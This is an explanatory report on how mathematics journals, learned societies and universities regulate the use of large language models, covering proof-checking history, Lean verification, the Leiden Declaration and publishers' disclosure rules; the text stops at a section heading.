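# Rules on using large language models in mathematics: what journals, societies and universities require

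## What did mathematics expect of its authors and students before language models?

Since 2023 mathematics journals, learned societies, preprint servers and universities have written rules on the use of large language models. A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers prompts in words, formulas or code. The rules cover whether authors must report using one, who can count as an author, what referees may do with a manuscript, and what students may use for homework, examinations and theses. Most of them assume older customs about how mathematicians decide that a proof is right, what authors promise by putting their names on a paper, and how much help a student may accept. These customs differ from those in laboratory science, which causes some of the friction over the new rules.

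### Certainty and understanding

A proof derives a statement from agreed assumptions by steps of logic, so anyone who accepts the assumptions must accept the conclusion. It can establish a claim for every whole number, while a computer that checks the first trillion leaves infinitely many unchecked. Mathematicians can therefore usually settle disputes. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, recall that Edward Nelson announced in 2011 that the standard axioms of arithmetic were inconsistent, a claim far outside the mainstream. Critics pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument, and the dispute ended when Nelson acknowledged it.

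Mathematicians want understanding as well as certainty. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston argued that the profession's real product is human understanding, and that a proof is valuable because it helps people think. He also wrote that the written record only loosely matches what mathematicians know. As a graduate student, he came across published theorems that specialists generally knew to be false. He attributed the reliability of mathematics more to "mathematicians thinking carefully and critically about mathematical ideas" than to the checking of formal steps.

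The main shortcut experienced readers take is what Klowden and Tao call a "smell test". Before checking any line, they get a sense of whether the argument has a strategy, where its hard part lies, and whether the author seems to know where that is. This has worked tolerably well because people who lack the intuition to prove a theorem tend to write papers that also look wrong on the surface.

### From preprint to journal

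A new result usually appears first as a preprint, a paper that its authors make public before peer review. Most mathematics preprints go to arXiv, a server launched in 1991. The European Mathematical Society's *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2025) treats this as standard practice and sending the same paper to two journals at once as bad practice. The journal's editor may reject the paper directly or send it to a referee, an expert who checks it and reports back. Under the Code, referees should try to validate a paper's correctness, significance, novelty and clarity. The Code gives more than a year without word from the journal as an example of excessive delay.

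Referees check less than outsiders tend to assume. Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, collects accounts of this in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of proof-checking. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote in a journal of the American Mathematical Society that he thought most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Editors of leading journals told the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen that they first judge a paper's importance, based on quick opinions, and that the check for correctness comes later, is slow, and offers no guarantee. Klowden and Tao add that papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages, and that often only the most prominent results are checked line by line.

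Refereeing can catch serious errors. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, questions from one referee, Nick Katz, exposed a gap that took Wiles and Richard Taylor a year to repair. But the theorem was unusually famous and the referees unusually expert. Journal publication is also neither necessary nor sufficient for mathematicians to accept a proof. Grigori Perelman never submitted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture to a journal, and mathematicians accepted it after other teams had written out the details. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture was refereed and published in 2021, but most mathematicians still do not accept it.

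### What a name on a paper promises

The European Mathematical Society puts final responsibility for a published work on its authors. Its 2025 Code has a passage on AI, but most of the duties it sets out are much older. Authors must try to find out whether their result is new, credit the people they learned from (in conversation as well as in print), try to ensure that the mathematics is right, and correct it when it is not. They should announce a theorem only if they believe they can supply full details soon, because a bare claim discourages others from working on the problem. Every named author shares responsibility for the whole paper. Accountability here means the duty to answer for a work's correctness, citations and honesty, and to bear the penalty if they fail.

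Mathematicians share responsibility for a joint paper and traditionally list their names alphabetically. In a laboratory science, the order of names often signals who did what, with the person who ran the experiments first and the head of the group last. The American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015) explains that joint research in most areas of mathematics is a sharing of ideas that nobody can divide up afterwards, and that asking who contributed which idea is often meaningless. Almost 60% of joint papers from 2009 to 2013 listed their authors alphabetically. The share was not higher because areas closer to the laboratory sciences partly follow those sciences' customs.

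A typical mathematics paper also has no methods section. A chemist describes instruments, materials and software so that another laboratory can repeat the work. In mathematics the reader repeats the work by reading the proof, and authors usually leave out how they found it, such as the failed attempts, the examples on a blackboard and the numerical experiments that suggested the right statement. A rule written for biologists that tells authors to describe their use of a model under "Methods" and to specify each contributor's role is therefore hard to apply in mathematics, where papers usually lack that section and the contributors may not have had separate roles.

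Before language models, mathematicians were expected to give readers a complete argument and to credit people and their papers. They were not expected to record how they found the argument. By convention, they thanked a colleague for a useful remark but did not acknowledge a pocket calculator, and this practice did not provide for a tool that makes useful remarks.

### The rules for students

The American Mathematical Society addresses its ethical guidelines to people involved in educating mathematicians as well as to researchers, but departments and individual instructors set the working rules on coursework, which varied. Students could often discuss homework problems together, but each then had to write the solution alone, name the people who had helped, and cite any book or website that had supplied an idea. On take-home exams, which were stricter, students could typically consult their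 notes and perhaps the textbook, but not each other.

These rules resemble research norms on credit but are the opposite of those on joint work. Researchers who work together need not say who had the idea, but students must keep their work separable because a grade belongs to one person and the instructor, who already has the answer, wants to know whether the student can find it. Enforcement relied heavily on trust, though there was also some practical protection against cheating. Copied solutions often shared the same odd mistake, and a student who wanted someone else to do the work had to find a willing and competent person. Websites that sold or shared solutions had weakened that protection well before language models arrived.

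### The precedent: proofs that needed a computer

Mathematicians had argued about computers in proofs before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. They reduced all possible maps to a finite set of configurations and had a computer check them, which no person could do by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that accepting such a proof let an element of experiment into mathematics. Thurston thought that few people doubted the theorem or the proof, and that people were disappointed because they still wanted to understand why the theorem was true.

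The *Annals of Mathematics* struggled to referee a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid stacking of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales announced the proof, completed with Samuel Ferguson, in 1998. It ran to some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. A panel of referees worked on it for years and, as Fukui recounts, said it was "99% certain" of the proof but could not check all the calculations. The journal printed the main paper in 2005 with that caveat.

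Hales had meanwhile started a project, Flyspeck, to produce a formal proof: one written in a language so explicit that a computer can check every step back to the axioms. The software for this is a proof assistant, and its core, the kernel, is the only part that can approve a step. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, report the outcome. They first had to pin down the claim itself. For balls of radius 1, they stated that for every packing there is a constant $c$ such that any spherical container of radius $r \ge 1$ holds the centres of at most

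$$\frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2$$

balls. The first term is the number that the 74% density allows. The second covers the error at the container's edge, and its share shrinks to nothing as $r$ grows. The hardest group of calculations behind the proof took about 5,000 processor hours to verify. The team worked in two proof assistants: HOL Light, whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long, and Isabelle, which they used to check the list of possible counterexamples. A reader who accepts the result is trusting both programs, the step that joins their results, and the statement above.

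The team corrected hundreds of small errors and one that was more serious. They had also rewritten the proof so that a computer could check it, so they declined to say that the 1998 original was free of mistakes. Georges Gonthier had completed the same kind of check for the four-colour theorem in 2005.

Mathematical societies turned this experience into modest rules. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) call for enough detail that experts can validate the proof and examine every relevant calculation, which generally means complete descriptions of the algorithms and access to the software. The London Mathematical Society's *Computer Aided Proofs* (2024) requires authors to state in the body of the paper where and how they used the computer, and to deposit readable code. It also says that reviewers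 might not check that code line by line.

This precedent only partly applies to language models. Appel, Haken and Hales had to disclose their use of a computer because their proofs depended on it, and a reader could run the program again. When a model suggests a clever lemma, a reader has nothing to rerun, and once a person has written out and checked the argument, the proof's correctness doesn't depend on the model. The older rules therefore strongly support disclosure when a proof depends on the machine, but offer little guidance when the machine only suggested the idea.

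### Lean, and what its approval covers

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians today. According to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), its main attraction is Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already verified. Once Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the remaining doubt is whether the formal statement is the right one, since a correct proof of the wrong statement is worthless. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed what to check in AI-written Lean code: whether the formal statement matches the theorem in ordinary mathematics, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not a similar one, and whether it could be exploiting a bug in Lean, which has had at least one.

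The third test catches real cases. Among some 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code did not even state the paper's main theorem (quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer, 2026). OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

### Where models stood in late 2026

OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only briefly, so at a typical moment they focus much less sharply than in the worst case. Mathematicians had settled the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and implies two other central conjectures of analysis. The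 model produced it on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding them.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open question about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with the company's model Claude, and the proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct and passes all four of Buzzard's tests. There was no paper to referee. Written versions had run past 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), and Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Five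 days after the release others had cut the code to about 113,000 lines, but explaining the proof will take longer.

An author's name on a paper used to imply, at a minimum, that the author could explain the argument. Now a correct proof can exist before anyone understands it. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a machine produces a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known the theorem was true, but would still have had to discover everything that made the real proof important. If a machine proved the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, the formal check would at least make the result certain. An author who posts a model's proof without formally checking or understanding it can neither vouch that it is correct nor explain it.

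Papers have also become cheap to write. OpenAI released hundreds of them on 6 October 2026, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. Within four days OpenAI had repaired fourteen proofs and withdrawn three, none of which had come with Lean code. Checking is getting faster too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, reports that Anthropic's agents needed 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September and 30 hours by November. But somebody still has to compare the formal and informal statements, judge novelty and read the paper, and the reading is unpleasant. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* relays Terence Tao's complaint that a model may spend pages on something obvious and then compress the hardest step into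 a few sentences. A referee then can't rely on the smell test and has more work per page than with a human author's paper.

Language models could solve homework problems before they could solve research problems. In 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reported that the model scored 94.6%, without tools, on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Models that now settle research conjectures have little trouble with an undergraduate problem sheet. Students who use a model don't need a friend willing to share answers, and two of them won't necessarily make the same odd mistake, as they might if one had copied from the other. A correct take-home solution is no longer good evidence that the student who handed it in could have found it.

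## Who has written the common principles, and what do they say?

Publishers and learned societies set their own rules for their journals, and universities set theirs for their departments. Several groups of mathematicians have written principles on AI, intended as a common starting point for these rules. The principles bind nobody until a journal, department or funder adopts them. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 has the most institutional backing.

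There is a precedent for a mathematical society adopting general guidance on research publishing as policy. In February 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body whose guidance many journals follow, stated that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. COPE has no authority over mathematicians, but a committee used its wording in the American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

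### The American societies

In 2023 Bryna Kra, then president of the American Mathematical Society (AMS), convened an advisory group on AI for a two-year term. Its chair was Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI and Scholarly Societies* (2023). The AMS's *Advisory Group On Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical Community Past Members* lists eleven people for that year, including Heather Macbeth and Emily Riehl, who both work with proof assistants. The group's brief, set out in the AMS's *Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical Community*, covered the part mathematics plays in building AI and the effects of AI on research, publishing, teaching and the community, but did not include drafting rules.

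The American Mathematical Society also issued white papers. In January 2024 it prepared one for a briefing of Congress, arguing that AI needs mathematics, for example to determine when a system trained in one setting will work in another. By July three committees had added discussion papers on teaching, publishing and the profession, the last titled *Questions artificial intelligence raises for the mathematics profession*. The paper on publishing considers what AI means for peer review.

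The Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) set up an AI task force, whose report, *The Role of Applied Mathematics in a New Era of Artificial Intelligence*, came out in February 2026. In May SIAM's newspaper ran *A Contract of Trust*, an article on AI in submissions to the society's journals. *Report of the 2026 Workshop on Next-Generation Ecosystems for Scientific Computing* (2026), by computational scientists, cites both. SIAM already had a rule that allows its authors to use AI but requires them to acknowledge it, according to *Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM)*, a summary of the policy by the software company BioRender.

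### How the Leiden Declaration came about

In September 2025 about 60 people from ten countries met at the Lorentz Center, a workshop venue at Leiden University in the Netherlands, for the conference Mechanization and Mathematical Research. They included mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists, and some had worked in industry or government. The five organisers, including Venkatesh, later published their own recommendations in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026). They urge mathematicians to protect their intellectual autonomy, rethink how they work, broaden what they teach and build infrastructure suited to academic needs.

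Participants decided to write a joint statement, modelled on earlier ones about open science and data. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology convened a working group of sixteen, including Kra, which spent eight months on it and collected comments on an early draft. The statement is 11 pages long. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI in the group, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*) that, in Ochigame's experience, no other text of that length had involved so much debate. Another member, Michael Harris of Columbia University, wrote on his blog, Silicon Reckoner (2026), that the group had considered several options for the statement's scope and that its members' relations to AI were "extremely varied". This probably explains why the text contains both practical advice on citations and a call to regulate the AI industry.

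The group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) on 2 June. A few weeks earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Outsiders could not use the model, and Ochigame cited the case as a reason to worry about closed access and poor attribution.

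The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the worldwide federation of national mathematical organisations, endorsed the Declaration on the day it appeared. The IMU has no power over journals, but its Committee on Publishing, led by Ilka Agricola, followed the drafting. The IMU informs its member organisations of the committee's recommendations by circular letter, according to its *Documents produced or endorsed by CoP*. Its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, said he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence of the Declaration, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*.

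The Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, the Mathlib Initiative, and the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University had also endorsed the text by late November. The list of endorsers did not include the AMS or SIAM, although the working group says both have produced related material.

Individuals can sign too. The Leiden Declaration had just over 130 signatures at publication, and its *Signatories* page showed 4,487 on 4 December 2026. The signatories don't all want the same thing. David Owen, a retired Carnegie Mellon professor, signed because he thinks distrust could cancel much of the progress AI offers unless the field agrees on good practice. Roland Miyamoto of the University of Oldenburg wrote that he had never used AI and would like to keep it that way. A signature is therefore decent evidence that someone shares the general concern, but only weak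 evidence that they support any particular recommendation.

### What the Declaration asks of mathematicians

The working group begins with the values it wants to preserve and the threats it sees to them. Proofs are supposed to give certainty and understanding, but models produce convincing arguments with errors that are hard to find. Authors take credit for their results, but models return other people's ideas without citing them. The group wants anyone with the expertise to be able to check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment, but companies keep their methods private. Portegies's example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three difficult competition problems in 2024, more than a year before the company published the methods in a peer-reviewed journal. The group also fears that companies will steer research towards questions that suit their models.

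The group then makes twenty-three recommendations, eleven of which concern individual mathematicians. The first is that authors disclose their tools in a section headed "Tool and computational resource disclosure". Mathematics papers have traditionally had no place for an AI-use statement (the passage in which authors say whether and how they used AI), and this section provides one. The recommendation covers proof assistants and other mathematical software as well as language models, and it sets no lower limit on the use that must be reported. Read literally, it would require an author to report a computer algebra system that had checked one integral, which many mathematicians would have left out before. It also does not separate mathematical use, where a model helps with ideas, calculations or proofs, from language use, where it helps only with wording, translation, typesetting or figures.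 A journal that adopts the recommendation has to set a lower limit and separate the two kinds of use itself.

Human authors remain fully responsible for correctness and for complete, accurate citations. They can't blame the model for a false lemma or a hallucinated reference, which is a model's citation of a work that doesn't exist. Authors had the same responsibility before language models. The group doesn't say that authors must understand the proofs they answer for, and this omission matters more now than it did before.

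The group also says that credit belongs to people, because AI may hide the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. This principle rules out naming a model as an author, but it doesn't settle whether credit should go to the person who typed the prompt, the engineers who built the model, or the mathematicians whose papers it was trained on.

The recommendation on attribution goes further than older codes. Mathematicians have always had to look for earlier work and cite it. The group argues that because automated tools are known to be bad at this, people who use them must actively look for and credit the sources that made the result possible. If they cannot do this satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper. For instance, an author might write that a model proposed the key construction, that a search found two similar ones, and that its origin remains unclear. Readers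 would then know that someone else may deserve credit.

Several other recommendations are meant to keep AI use from burdening colleagues. Authors should make refereeing easier by giving precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs. Referees should follow the publisher's rules on AI and be open about any use those rules allow. The group also asks mathematicians to consider whether a small or non-proprietary system would do, whether they need AI at all, and whether protecting the field's values might be "worth a delay in obtaining results". The last of the eleven recommendations is to weigh the ethical consequences of one's research and, if necessary, withdraw from harmful work.

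### What it asks of societies and funders

Eight recommendations are for mathematical organisations and non-profit funders. The group wants societies to lead in writing rules for publishing and refereeing, including disclosure, attribution and authorship, to supplement publishers' existing rules. It also wants societies to prepare to step in when someone claims a major result "using unconventional means".

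The group recommends matching the standard of rigour to the risks of the tool, and offers four examples: a human description of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, a cross-check of theory against computation, and outside review before submission. These protect against different failures. A formal check catches subtle errors that a human description may repeat, but it doesn't explain the idea to a reader. The November proof of the Riemann Hypothesis passed its Lean check with no accompanying paper, so it would satisfy the example of formal verification but not that of a human description. The group says only that standards "might include" these measures, so a journal would have to decide which to require.

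The group also recommends that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed venues, with press releases and blog posts in a supporting role. It wants societies to draft sample licences that protect authors, but its wording on consent is slightly muddled. It says that nobody should train on an author's material without consent, which suggests asking first, but then says that publishing agreements should let authors opt out, which leaves it to the author to object. It says that funders should support public laboratories that are financially and administratively independent of industry, and should consider the Declaration's values when they assess joint projects with companies. It also says that academics who negotiate with a company should have access to a lawyer.

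The Declaration also makes four recommendations to policymakers, including regulating the industry and paying for public computing. In a separate passage, it mainly asks companies to ensure that their collaborations with mathematicians meet the standards it sets for everyone else. Ochigame considers this the most important part, though the group acknowledges that it is also the part over which mathematicians have the least influence.

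### Two statements of September 2026

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists published their own declaration. Tao (2026) gives the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and explains that the signatories wrote it within about a week and regretted having no time for the kind of consultation behind the Leiden text. They argue that solving famous problems is a proxy for understanding, and that companies which chase solutions as a benchmark harm that understanding. They propose no specific rules for journals or departments to adopt. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reports more than 7,000 signatures after one week, well above what the Leiden Declaration has gathered in six months.

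Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the two responses. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, even though its proof covers thousands of pages and decades of work and no one person can fully absorb it. Nguyen expects that groups of mathematicians will similarly interpret what AI produces. This answers the worry that nobody will understand the results, but only if enough people are willing to do the interpreting, and the Medallists complain partly that companies take this willingness for granted.

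Four days after the Medallists, three mathematicians at German universities published a set of principles that journals and departments could use. In *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) start by rejecting blanket bans, which they think would not stop the technology for long and might push its use out of sight or into other research communities. The Leiden group doesn't ask for a ban either, but dwells on reasons to hesitate before using AI, whereas Alfes and her colleagues assume widespread use and ask how to organise it.

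Their nine principles include a disclosure rule that is narrower than Leiden's and easier to apply: authors must report any use that is relevant to the substance or the method. Using a model to suggest a lemma would clearly qualify and using one to check spelling would not, but people might disagree about a translation that changed the structure of an argument. The principles also require authors not to leave the work of presenting and verifying a result to others. Posting 200 unedited pages from a model does this, even with a perfect AI-use statement.

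The sharpest difference is over authorship. The Leiden group wants specific authors to keep taking credit for a result and answering for its correctness. Alfes and colleagues think AI has already broken this link between author and result, because a person can now publish a correct theorem without having contributed much to it or understood it. They conclude that a published result is not enough to establish authorship or to judge a mathematician's competence. They say mathematicians should make human contributions as visible as possible and keep reviewing the criteria for authorship and recognition as practice changes. That is hard to reconcile with the custom of not dividing up credit for joint work, and they acknowledge that some collective achievements have no clear individual shares. They offer no test for deciding who has contributed enough to count as an author.

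Another principle is that people may not delegate critical judgement or responsibility for published results to AI, though AI may help them form a judgement. This could be the paper's most useful idea for a department, because it raises the question of which skills mathematicians must have themselves. The paper leaves most of the list of those skills for the community to write.

Two principles concern unpublished ideas, which the Leiden group treats mainly through copyright. A mathematician who discusses a half-finished proof with a model sends it to a company that may be working on the same problem. Alfes and her colleagues want universities to obtain AI services that use such conversations only to provide the answer and require explicit consent for any other use, including training and the provider's own research. They also want the companies to have internal barriers that outsiders can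 audit, and compare these to the safeguards that stop a stockbroker from trading ahead of a client's order. An individual researcher cannot negotiate such terms with a large company, but a university that buys access for thousands of people has a better chance.

Under the other principles, mathematicians should decide which questions matter, regardless of a problem's marketing value. Doctoral students and others without permanent jobs face many of the immediate risks, so people in secure posts should give them a real part in the decisions. Nobody should suffer merely for declining to use a particular commercial system. The three call the whole set provisional.

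### Objections to the Declaration

The Leiden Declaration sets no penalties and names no body to hear complaints, so a signatory who hides a model's part in a proof breaks a promise but faces no consequence under the text. The Carnegie Mellon institute, which supports the declaration, calls its recommendations "intentionally modest" and hopes that institutions will turn them into policies. Karthik Ganapathy, one of the sixteen, describes them in UC San Diego's *A Call for the Ethical Use of AI in Mathematics* as minimal baselines that mathematicians broadly agree on, and says they should help shield the field from market pressure.

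The COPE precedent supports this reply up to a point, because a non-binding text gains force when a body that can reject papers adopts it. However, COPE's statement about authorship is easy to adopt because editors can see whether a model is listed as an author, but they can't see whether an author made a serious effort to trace an idea. Signing a declaration is also easy, so signatures give little indication of what people do in practice, and the IMU's endorsement doesn't oblige any journal to change its instructions. *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an August 2026 essay, calls the Declaration an excellent starting point, which seems about right.

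The mathematician David Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, doubts that the attribution duty can ensure credit for human work. Mathematicians normally cite the results they use directly, but not the earlier results those depend on. As machine proofs build on other machine proofs, human work will move further back in the chain, and even authors who follow this custom perfectly will stop citing it. He sees nothing in the recommendations that would prevent this. He also suggests that some loss of credit may be acceptable in exchange for faster progress, since mathematical truths belong to everyone.

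The Declaration partly addresses the problem by telling authors to say when attribution fails. An author who has searched properly and found nothing can then fulfil the duty by saying so. This doesn't restore credit to the person whose idea the model absorbed, and a careless author can say the same after a five-minute search. A journal could reduce that abuse by asking what the author searched for and where. Addressing the slow dilution that Bachman describes would require a change in how mathematicians cite or in what hiring committees count.

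Bachman also complains, more broadly, that the group defends the culture of mathematics more than its values. He asks what should happen if the shortest proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 10 billion lines, so that a machine could find and verify it but nobody could read it in a lifetime, a case the Declaration does not cover. He wrote this in June 2026. The first real case, the machine-checked proof that arrived in November, is far shorter. The problem for now is that too little of it has been explained, and people can work on that. Bachman recommends developing new forms of recognition and new standards for publication and tenure, and Alfes and her colleagues proposed something similar three months later.

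Another objection is that disclosure may penalise honest people. Max Lieblich of the University of Washington argued in October that treating AI as something one "discloses" builds shame into the rule. According to the summary in *No. 031* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026), he would instead treat a model's contribution like a person's, with co-authorship if it is substantial and thanks if it is minor. Co-authorship for a model contradicts both the Declaration and the COPE statement, because a model cannot answer for errors.

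The worry about incentives remains even without that remedy. The Leiden group wants tougher standards for results from automated tools, perhaps including outside review before submission. Authors who report using such a tool may then face extra checks that they could have avoided by keeping quiet. But the Declaration asks people to report all mathematical software, so nearly every paper would have a disclosure section, and including one would carry little stigma. Whether disclosure should be compulsory depends on how many authors comply and what happens to those who do.

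### The Simons programme

Mathematicians need time to turn principles into working standards. On 15 October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026), a private American funder of mathematics and science, announced a $15 million programme to help mathematicians deal with AI. The sum combines money and other resources from the foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI, with the two companies contributing tools and computing power as well as cash. OpenAI pledged $5 million of it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The programme will support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, fund workshops on standards for evaluating it, and give researchers access to AI tools.

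OpenAI's repository alone listed 719 mathematical manuscripts in mid-October. Reading them takes skilled labour that universities have no budget for, and it seems fair for a company that creates this work to help pay for it.

As Torres points out, it is a problem that two companies are helping to fund the standards by which mathematicians will judge their products. The foundation runs the open call for proposals, which keeps the companies somewhat removed from choosing who gets grants but does less to prevent subtler pressures. A mathematician who hopes for another grant, or who relies on free access to a company's model, has a reason to soften criticism of that company. Company-funded workshops might also spend more time on whether proofs are correct, which suits the companies, than on whether there was a need for 719 manuscripts at once.

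The programme falls short of one recommendation in the Leiden Declaration, which calls for laboratories financially independent of industry. However, the programme is a set of grants and workshops, and the Declaration accepts collaboration with companies on conditions. One condition is that contributors remain free to speak openly about a company's policies and priorities. For the Simons grants, that would mean a grant-holder could publish a harsh assessment of an OpenAI or Anthropic proof without the company's approval and without losing access to the model needed for further work.

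## What does a mathematics journal require of an author who used a language model?

The large mathematics publishers let authors use language models if they take responsibility for everything in the paper and report at least some of what the model did. Nearly all of these publishers refuse to list a model as an author. They disagree about much else, including whether an author has to mention that a lemma came from a model.

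### The COPE statement

The American Mathematical Society (AMS) uses COPE's February 2023 statement word for word as its rule. Authors who use AI to write the manuscript, make images, or collect and analyse data must report in the "Materials and Methods (or similar section)" which tool they used and how. COPE presented the statement as support for a position that medical editors had already taken. The statement's list of uses suits a medical paper but omits a mathematician's main work, which is finding and proving statements.

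Read literally, the rule reverses the priorities of mathematics, because an author must disclose that a model polished the introduction but not that it supplied the central idea, if she wrote up the idea in her own words. An editor could reasonably read "writing" to include the second case, and many authors would mention the idea anyway. But the AMS adopted COPE's wording without adapting it to mathematics or explaining what counts as a "similar section" in a paper made up of an introduction, theorems and proofs. The wording on the society's page was still unaltered in May 2024, and it is unclear whether the AMS has revised it since.

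### What an author has to report

The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an extract from the ethical policy for its journals, requires authors to declare AI tools that they used to generate ideas, perform calculations, construct or verify proofs, improve language, "or in any other manner". This covers all mathematical and language use, however minor. A mathematician who asks a model whether a lemma looks plausible, and then proves it alone, should therefore declare it.

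The London Mathematical Society (LMS) requires authors to report other mathematical software only if they used it for substantial parts of the work. An author who checks a single integral with a language model has to report it, but one who uses a computer algebra system does not. Under the Leiden Declaration, authors would report both. The LMS distinction is defensible because a model's mistakes are harder to predict, but it is becoming awkward to apply now that a model may itself call a computer algebra system to do the integral.

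The *Annals of Mathematics* *Submission Guidelines* require an AI-use statement in every manuscript, even if the author used no AI. An author who wants to hide a model's help therefore has to write something false. At an LMS journal, a paper without a statement may come from someone who used no model, forgot to disclose its use, or preferred not to say.

*Annals* authors should describe any idea or proof that a model contributed and specify where it appears in the paper. This clause fits mathematics best because it attaches the disclosure to a lemma or a paragraph and doesn't need a methods section. It is less clear about a model that reads a finished proof and finds nothing wrong, since that model has contributed neither an idea nor a proof. The LMS explicitly requires authors to report that use, because the model helped to verify a proof. An *Annals* author could reasonably think that a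 general line in the statement is enough, or that the check needs no mention.

Some journals from Mathematical Sciences Publishers (MSP), a non-profit publisher, have a shorter rule. The *Pacific Journal of Mathematics* requires authors to acknowledge any help that AI gave with the paper's arguments or citations, and MSP's *Submission guidelines* for *Mathematica Scandinavica* have the same wording. Other MSP journals may not have such a clause. *Geometry & Topology*'s *Submission Guidelines* had none in early 2025, though they linked to separate pages on policy and ethics. Authors therefore need to check the journal's rules as well as the publisher's.

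General publishers also write for chemists and historians, and some of their rules have the same gap as COPE's. Cambridge University Press' *Preparing your materials* requires authors to declare AI that they used to generate text or images, to translate, or to analyse or extract insights from "data or other materials". It does not mention proofs, and a half-finished argument counts as "other materials" only on a generous reading. Cambridge University Press' *AI Policy for Content Creators* (2024) is broader and vaguer, requiring authors to declare and clearly explain the use of AI in all work they submit. Given both documents, an author who used AI on a proof would do best to declare it.

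De Gruyter Brill's *AI-Policy for Authors* leaves more to the author's judgement. Authors must disclose a tool when its output has "significantly contributed" to any part of the manuscript, and they must describe AI that was part of a study's design or methodology. A model's proof of the main theorem is clearly significant, but its suggestion to try induction on the dimension might be the decisive step or a trivial one that the author would soon have thought of, and only the author can know which.

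*Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sets out a framework, issued in August 2026, that sorts uses by risk into green, amber and red. Polishing language is green. Comparing one's results with the existing literature is amber, which means that the author may do it with human oversight and disclosure. Using a model to "generate core research reasoning without disclosure" is red, which means that authors may not do it. With disclosure it is presumably amber, but the framework isn't explicit about this, and one of its core principles is that AI must not determine conclusions. A proof determines a conclusion, so the most natural reading is that a person must check the proof and decide to rely on it. A mathematician can do this and can show a referee that they have done it.

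Springer Nature's other text, *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, is stricter about disclosure. Authors must declare any use of AI and should put an AI-use statement at the end of the paper. Unlike the *Annals* rule, the guidance does not explicitly require a statement from authors who did not use AI.

Under Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026), updated in June, authors report using a model to prepare the manuscript in a separate statement and using one in the research in the Methods section. Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, explains on Elsevier's behalf that research use covers research design, methods, data collection, analysis and interpretation. The distinction is fairly clear in a laboratory science, where the experiment is over before the writing starts, but mathematicians often find the gap in a proof while writing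 it up. Elsevier also counts "generate ideas" among the things a model may do during manuscript preparation, so an idea for a lemma could belong in either category.

### Is language use exempt?

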